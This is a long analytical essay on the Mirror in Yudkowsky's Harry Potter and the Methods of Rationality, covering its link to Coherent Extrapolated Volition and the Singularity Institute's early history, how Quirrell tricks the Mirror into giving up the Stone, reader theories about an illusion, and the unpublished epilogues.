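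The institute was still tiny three years later. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, Emerson (2004) thanked nine donors for March and April. The largest gave $7,000, and five regular donors together gave $280 a month. The institute was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of which would go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. He was one of two confirmed members of the team that would build the AI.

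The institute also divided its work much as the Atlanteans did. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) separated the problem of creating a mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world. Emerson reported in 2004 that the design for the mind was "close to completion", but that much work remained on making it friendly. The institute's policy was not to start a project that could threaten humanity's existence until somebody had proved that the result would be good for everyone. It never built the AI, so it had evidently underestimated the supposedly easier problem of creating a mind as well.

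Readers noticed the resemblance immediately. In the thread, skeptical_lurker asked whether MIRI's working conditions were pointlessly annoying, and linkhyrule5 replied that no major government was offering it large amounts of public money. Yudkowsky does not draw the parallel in the chapter, so it is an inference. A reader quoted an earlier comment in which he said that he felt strongly about keeping Friendly AI out of the story, and that he and his readers might have a problem if they could not discuss Harry Potter without bringing it up. This is weak evidence against the parallel, because he later put the name of his own proposal on the back of the Mirror. The small team, the looming catastrophe and the two unequal tasks match so well that he probably intended the parallel.

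The legend fits the institute in 2004 much better than it fits the institute's whole history, because not all rich people ignored it. MIRI counts 4,488 donors since its founding, ten of whom have each given at least $500,000. Those ten include the Thiel Foundation and Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

The Atlantean nobles are an even worse match for 2026, when governments and AI companies openly compete over who will build the most advanced AI and who will control it. Quirrell says that only "a less experienced cynic" would expect rulers to notice that somebody else might gain unchallengeable power, but today's rulers have noticed. The legend may still be right that the harder task gets neglected, because people can pay a great deal of attention to powerful AI without working on what it should value. If the nobles had joined the project to command the device,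 they might have finished the wish-granting part sooner and left even less time to make it safe.

### One patch after another

Yudkowsky gave a longer history of the novel's world in a 2025 interview with Gretta, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*. He calls it the Nested Nerfing Hypothesis, after the gamers' word for making something less powerful. He imagines that magic repeatedly comes close to destroying civilisation, and each time somebody casts a spell to limit it. Each limit has loopholes, so later wizards find ways around it and the danger returns.

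On this hypothesis, even the laws of physics are a spell. Yudkowsky reasons that a magical universe could produce an ordinary-looking one, but an ordinary universe could never produce magic. The spell has flaws, and conscious beings are still born with magic. Somebody therefore creates a "Muggle chromosome", which makes a person's brain use its own magic to cancel that magic out. Mutations sometimes damage this chromosome, and wizards reappear. Atlantis grows powerful and erases itself from time. Medieval wizards then become dangerous, and Merlin imposes the Interdict of Merlin, which allows powerful spells to pass only from one living mind to another, not through books. The Interdict has loopholes too, such as the very long-lived serpent that Slytherin used to pass on ancient secrets.

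Yudkowsky calls this a rationalisation, in the ordinary sense of making up reasons afterwards, and doesn't offer it as the hidden truth of the novel. He says the real explanation is that Rowling invented a magic system for a children's book. He discusses Atlantis in the interview but doesn't mention the Mirror's makers, so it does not confirm the story on the wall.

Everyone else in this history tried to make magic safer by giving people less of it, and the limits kept failing. The makers wanted to leave magic unlimited but keep its use from ending in disaster. That was more ambitious, and they ran out of time. But Merlin, who thought other powerful magic so dangerous that he kept it out of books, was willing to leave the Mirror unsealed.

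## Does the Mirror ever act on anyone's extrapolated volition in the story?

No scene in HPMOR clearly shows the Mirror acting on anyone's extrapolated volition. In the struggle over the Philosopher's Stone, the Mirror gives the Stone to a man who is mistaken about who he is, and Dumbledore then uses the Mirror as a trap. Both events make sense if the Mirror responds only to its user's commands and to what people currently think and want.

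### Guessing the rule

In HPMOR, Quirrell does not know the condition under which the Mirror gives up the Stone. Since Harry's first week at school, he had planned for Harry to fetch it in a noble attempt to save a dying teacher, Quirrell himself. Now he proposes that Harry try to fetch it to save the hostages and his friend Hermione. But Harry realizes that a trap that reacts to some general quality of Voldemort's could catch him too, because his personality is partly copied from Voldemort's. Neither of them dares to step in front of the Mirror.

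They try to work out what rule Dumbledore would have chosen, so that they can send somebody else or find a way round it.

| Possible rule | Suggested by | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants the Stone for a good purpose | Quirrell | Harry says Dumbledore knows how easily people wrongly believe they are doing right |
| The person does something arbitrary, involving coloured pyramids, mayonnaise and a hamster | Harry | Quirrell thinks the rule must concern deep desires |
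| The person does not want to use the Stone | Harry | Harry rejects it as too easy, because the story Quirrell told Nott would satisfy it |
| The person believes in an afterlife, where the Stone is hidden | Harry | Quirrell finds it plausible, because Dumbledore thinks Voldemort can't understand the acceptance of death |
| The person remembers putting the Stone there | Harry | Quirrell could stage the event with a false Stone and a false Mirror, but Dumbledore would expect that |

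Apart from the hamster, every suggestion concerns what somebody currently wants, believes or remembers. Harry's objection to the good-purpose rule raises a problem that CEV is meant to solve. If the Mirror could judge people by what they would want after learning more, Dumbledore could require a purpose that they would still have then, and sincere self-righteousness would not be enough. Neither Harry nor Quirrell considers such a rule. They can't understand the inscription, so they have little reason to think that the Mirror could apply one.

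### Copying a whole state of mind

Harry then stops trying to identify the rule. Whatever it is, Dumbledore must have left himself a way to take the Stone out once Voldemort is defeated and return it to the alchemist Nicholas Flamel. Something in Dumbledore's mind at that point would satisfy the rule, and anyone who copied his entire state of mind would copy that part too, without knowing which part it was.

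In the thread Gondolinian started, WalterL found a possible flaw in this plan. Dumbledore believes in a prophecy that Harry will defeat Voldemort, so he might treat a triumphant Dumbledore as a sign of deception and have the Mirror give that visitor a false Stone. The worry was reasonable, but the Stone proves to be real when Voldemort later uses it to help resurrect Hermione.

The copied state of mind also has to come from within, because the Mirror is said to disregard outside influence. Harry had once cast a hex on himself in Quirrell's Battle Magic class, and Quirrell realises that he could do the same with the Confundus Charm. The false belief would then result from his own choice.

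Quirrell asks whether the suggestion is a trap and insists that Harry answer in Parseltongue. Harry replies that an intention to trap Quirrell may have influenced him, but that he knows nothing Quirrell doesn't about whether the suggestion will work. A reader called Unnamed was surprised that Quirrell's plan was apparently to brainstorm with Harry and then try Harry's riskiest idea. Another reader, fezziwig, replied that the original plan had depended on Harry not knowing the truth, but that Quirrell should still have spent a few more minutes thinking.

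### The man who thinks he is Dumbledore

Quirrell makes Harry wear the Cloak of Invisibility and stand behind magical barriers. He then gives himself robes like Dumbledore's, points his wand at his own head and casts the charm. He walks up to the Mirror and greets Dumbledore's dead parents, his sister Ariana and his brother Aberforth. Harry sees only the room's reflection. Quirrell tells the family that Merlin's method has trapped Voldemort and that the Stone must go back to Flamel. Soon he is holding a jagged piece of red glass.

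Harry realises that the relatives are thinking like Quirrell. Aberforth seems to ask why Flamel should be allowed to keep the Stone if immortality is so bad. Quirrell has made himself think like his idea of Dumbledore, but forgotten to stop the imaginary Aberforth from asking questions that Dumbledore would miss. He has also given himself an impulse to step away from the Mirror once he has the Stone, but no reason to do it. When Ariana wants him to stay and talk, he can't explain why he must leave, and politely stays.

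The Mirror seems to accept this state of mind with all its mistakes. SilentCal suggested that the vision might be so simple because Quirrell's false Dumbledore lacks the full complexity of human wishes. But even a slight extrapolation should correct Quirrell's belief that he is Dumbledore. If he knew that he was Voldemort and that nobody had defeated him, he would no longer have a reason to return the Stone to Flamel.

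The trick works because the Mirror checks where a belief came from, not whether it is true. This is a sensible defence against somebody who bewitches an innocent person and sends them to fetch the Stone, but a person who can choose their own beliefs can get past it by finding out which belief the Mirror rewards and then sincerely holding it.

The Mirror could use a stricter test that traced the belief back to the choice behind it and showed that Quirrell had cast the charm to get the Stone for himself. But somebody would have to decide how far back the test should go, since people often have selfish reasons for beliefs they sincerely hold. Extrapolation avoids this difficulty because it corrects a false belief whether the person chose it, inherited it or reached it by mistake.

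Extrapolation would defeat the disguise, but it might not prevent the theft. Voldemort's desire for the Stone doesn't depend on a mistake about who he is, and he might still want it after learning everything relevant. A device that satisfied each viewer's own extrapolated volition could then give him the Stone without any trick. To keep it from him, the device would also have to follow a rule like Dumbledore's or count the wishes of the people he would harm.

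### The trap

The charm wears off while the man is still talking to Ariana. At the same instant, the real Dumbledore appears in the Mirror and says, "Hello, Tom."

The timing suggests that the trap also depends on the person's current state of mind. Voldemort stands in front of the Mirror for some time while he believes he is Dumbledore, and nothing attacks him until his own mind returns. If the trap responded to his extrapolated volition, it should have caught him as soon as he stepped into view. But Dumbledore was waiting inside the Mirror, and may have recognised Voldemort when his expression changed.

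In chapter 110, Dumbledore begins to seal Voldemort outside time. Killing him would not be enough, because Voldemort has made horcruxes, magical objects that let his spirit survive his body's death. Voldemort can't walk out of the Mirror's view, but the Mirror has power only over what it reflects, and the Cloak's wearer has no reflection. He tears the Cloak off Harry and puts it on, which frees him and leaves Harry in the trap. Dumbledore can no longer stop the process, so he turns it on himself. He throws aside his wand and a short rod of dark stone, and disappears.

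During this fight, the Mirror responds to Dumbledore's commands and to whose image it contains, neither of which requires extrapolating what anybody wants. Dumbledore saves Harry by his own decision, not because the Mirror predicted that he would wish to.

Harry stands in front of the Mirror without the Cloak. One reader on LessWrong asked why it was blank when it should have been showing him his CEV. Another, nitrat665, had hoped to see Harry's vision after chapter 109, and imagined him becoming an immortal intelligence that rebuilt Hermione atom by atom. Harry already wants to defeat death and save Hermione, so a mirror that showed his ordinary desires instead of his CEV might show much the same scene. For readers to tell the two apart, the Mirror would have to show Harry something he did not yet know he wanted.

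### Is Voldemort still looking at an illusion?

Some readers thought that Dumbledore had never been there. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, lists "still-in-the-mirror" theories among the memes that spread in HPMOR's Reddit community. In one of them, the Mirror is showing Voldemort a world in which he defeats Dumbledore, and later events are part of the illusion. If so, much of the novel's ending could be the Mirror's response to somebody's desire, or even to their extrapolated volition.

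The theory's main evidence is that Dumbledore behaves much as Voldemort might like him to. He admits feeling stupid for not noticing that Voldemort had possessed the Defense teacher, explains the trap while Voldemort still has time to escape it, and then loses to a clever opponent who is one move ahead. Some readers thought that he told Voldemort nothing Voldemort did not already know or suspect. They also found it odd that he compared Voldemort to an animal too stupid to understand that it was being sent away, which sounded more like pity than an insult.

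Other readers explained the scene without an illusion. The spell took time to build, so Dumbledore had a reason to keep Voldemort talking. Voldemort may also have deliberately waited until Dumbledore could no longer cancel the spell, so that taking the Cloak would force Dumbledore to choose between himself and Harry.

The best evidence against the illusion theory is that Harry sees Dumbledore too. As Jost pointed out after chapter 109, Harry could not see the relatives who appeared to the false Dumbledore, so each viewer evidently has a private vision. A defender of the theory could reply that Harry and Voldemort are both versions of Tom Riddle and that the Mirror treats them as one viewer. Another reader, cogitoprime, wondered whether it could show "the coherent desires shared between all Tom Riddles". But then Harry should have seen Ariana as well, unless the Confundus Charm had temporarily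 made Quirrell a different person. Harry was also still under the Cloak when Dumbledore appeared, and the Cloak is supposed to protect him from the Mirror's power.

Dumbledore also says that he laughed when he realised he had a good Voldemort to oppose the evil one. Readers connected this with chapter 17, where he laughs uncontrollably in front of Harry and Harry doesn't understand why. Quirrell was not in the room, so an illusion made only from his memories should not be able to refer to it. This is weaker evidence than Harry's seeing Dumbledore, because an illusion could invent a laugh that readers then matched to a real one.

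Later events make an illusion of Voldemort's desires still less likely, since he would hardly wish for them. By HPMOR's *Chapter 119*, Harry has defeated Voldemort and erased most of his memories, and Minerva McGonagall has become headmistress. In that chapter, an official tells Harry that Bartemius Crouch Jr. is among the dead Death Eaters, Voldemort's followers.

The theory's original evidence was that Dumbledore's mistakes looked suspicious because they suited Voldemort as he is now. A reader could reply that the Mirror shows an extrapolated volition, and that a wiser Voldemort might want to lose, but this undermines that evidence. If the illusion can also contain whatever an unimaginably improved Voldemort would want, almost any event would fit the theory.

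The highest-rated comment in the chapter 109 thread offered a rival theory. Izeinwinter proposed that Harry and Voldemort were the ones trapped in the Mirror, in a realm where time runs differently, and that Dumbledore was outside. Transfuturist hoped this would lead to a version of Yudkowsky's AI Box experiment, in which a person playing an AI tries to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. Nornagest doubted that a story set inside the Mirror could fill the remaining eleven chapters. Under this theory, the Mirror would be a prison, but it would not have to extrapolate anyone's volition.

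Yudkowsky contradicted both theories in 2025, when he told Gretta that Dumbledore was "snapped out of time, sealed inside the mirror". He added that Dumbledore had known something like this would happen and had prepared for it. The novel reveals only after chapter 110 that Dumbledore had been reading prophecies, which explains some of his strange behaviour.

Elsewhere in the interview, Yudkowsky warns that his private ideas about the characters don't become real "until the story proves it". His account of Dumbledore's fate deserves more weight because it describes events he had already published. He also explains how readers could find good evidence for things he never meant. While writing the time-travel plots, he thought only about the intended solution and didn't notice when the text supported another. Some readers argued that Quirrell was a time-travelling Harry, partly because the two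 feel a sense of doom near each other and Harry compares time-reversed matter to antimatter, which explodes on contact with matter. Yudkowsky had not intended that comparison as a clue.

### Does the plot need the Mirror?

Some readers were disappointed that the ending depended on the Mirror. In the thread Gondolinian started for chapter 112, a commenter called the last few chapters "wobbly" because the characters kept being rescued and then put in danger again. The commenter thought HPMOR's plots had always been weaker than its characters, and cited the Mirror as an example, along with Harry's improbable escapes from Azkaban, the wizard prison. But they suggested that readers enjoy what the novel does well and stop demanding so much from the plot.

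The complaint is fair for the Mirror. Quirrell explains most of its extraordinary powers only a few pages before he tries to get round them, so readers have little time to work out what it can do. But Yudkowsky does prepare readers for Dumbledore's appearance. In the chapter 109 thread, solipsist quoted an earlier remark by Quirrell that the missing headmaster might be in another "realm of existence". Quirrell had also told Harry he had a plan in case Dumbledore appeared.

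The plot needs a hiding place for the Stone and a trap that can catch the wrong person, but not a device that extrapolates anyone's volition. Yudkowsky could have kept Rowling's inscription without changing how Voldemort gets the Stone or how Dumbledore disappears, so he probably put CEV in the inscription for its meaning to readers rather than its use in the plot.

### The missing epilogues

An epilogue could still show the Mirror doing something new. Yudkowsky told Gretta in 2025 that he had written two. The first is set at the start of Harry's seventh year. Yudkowsky wrote it before finishing the novel, whose tone then changed, and he tries to rewrite it every year or two. The second begins right after the last chapter and was ready to publish, though he would have preferred to release the other one first.

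Yudkowsky said that the second epilogue might come out before 16 September 2025, but that otherwise readers might have to wait a while. There is no sign that either epilogue had appeared by December 2026. In March 2026, the encyclopedia entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* still listed 122 chapters and a final publication date of 14 March 2015. Yudkowsky left open the possibility that Dumbledore would return, but he did not say whether Dumbledore gets out of the Mirror in either epilogue.
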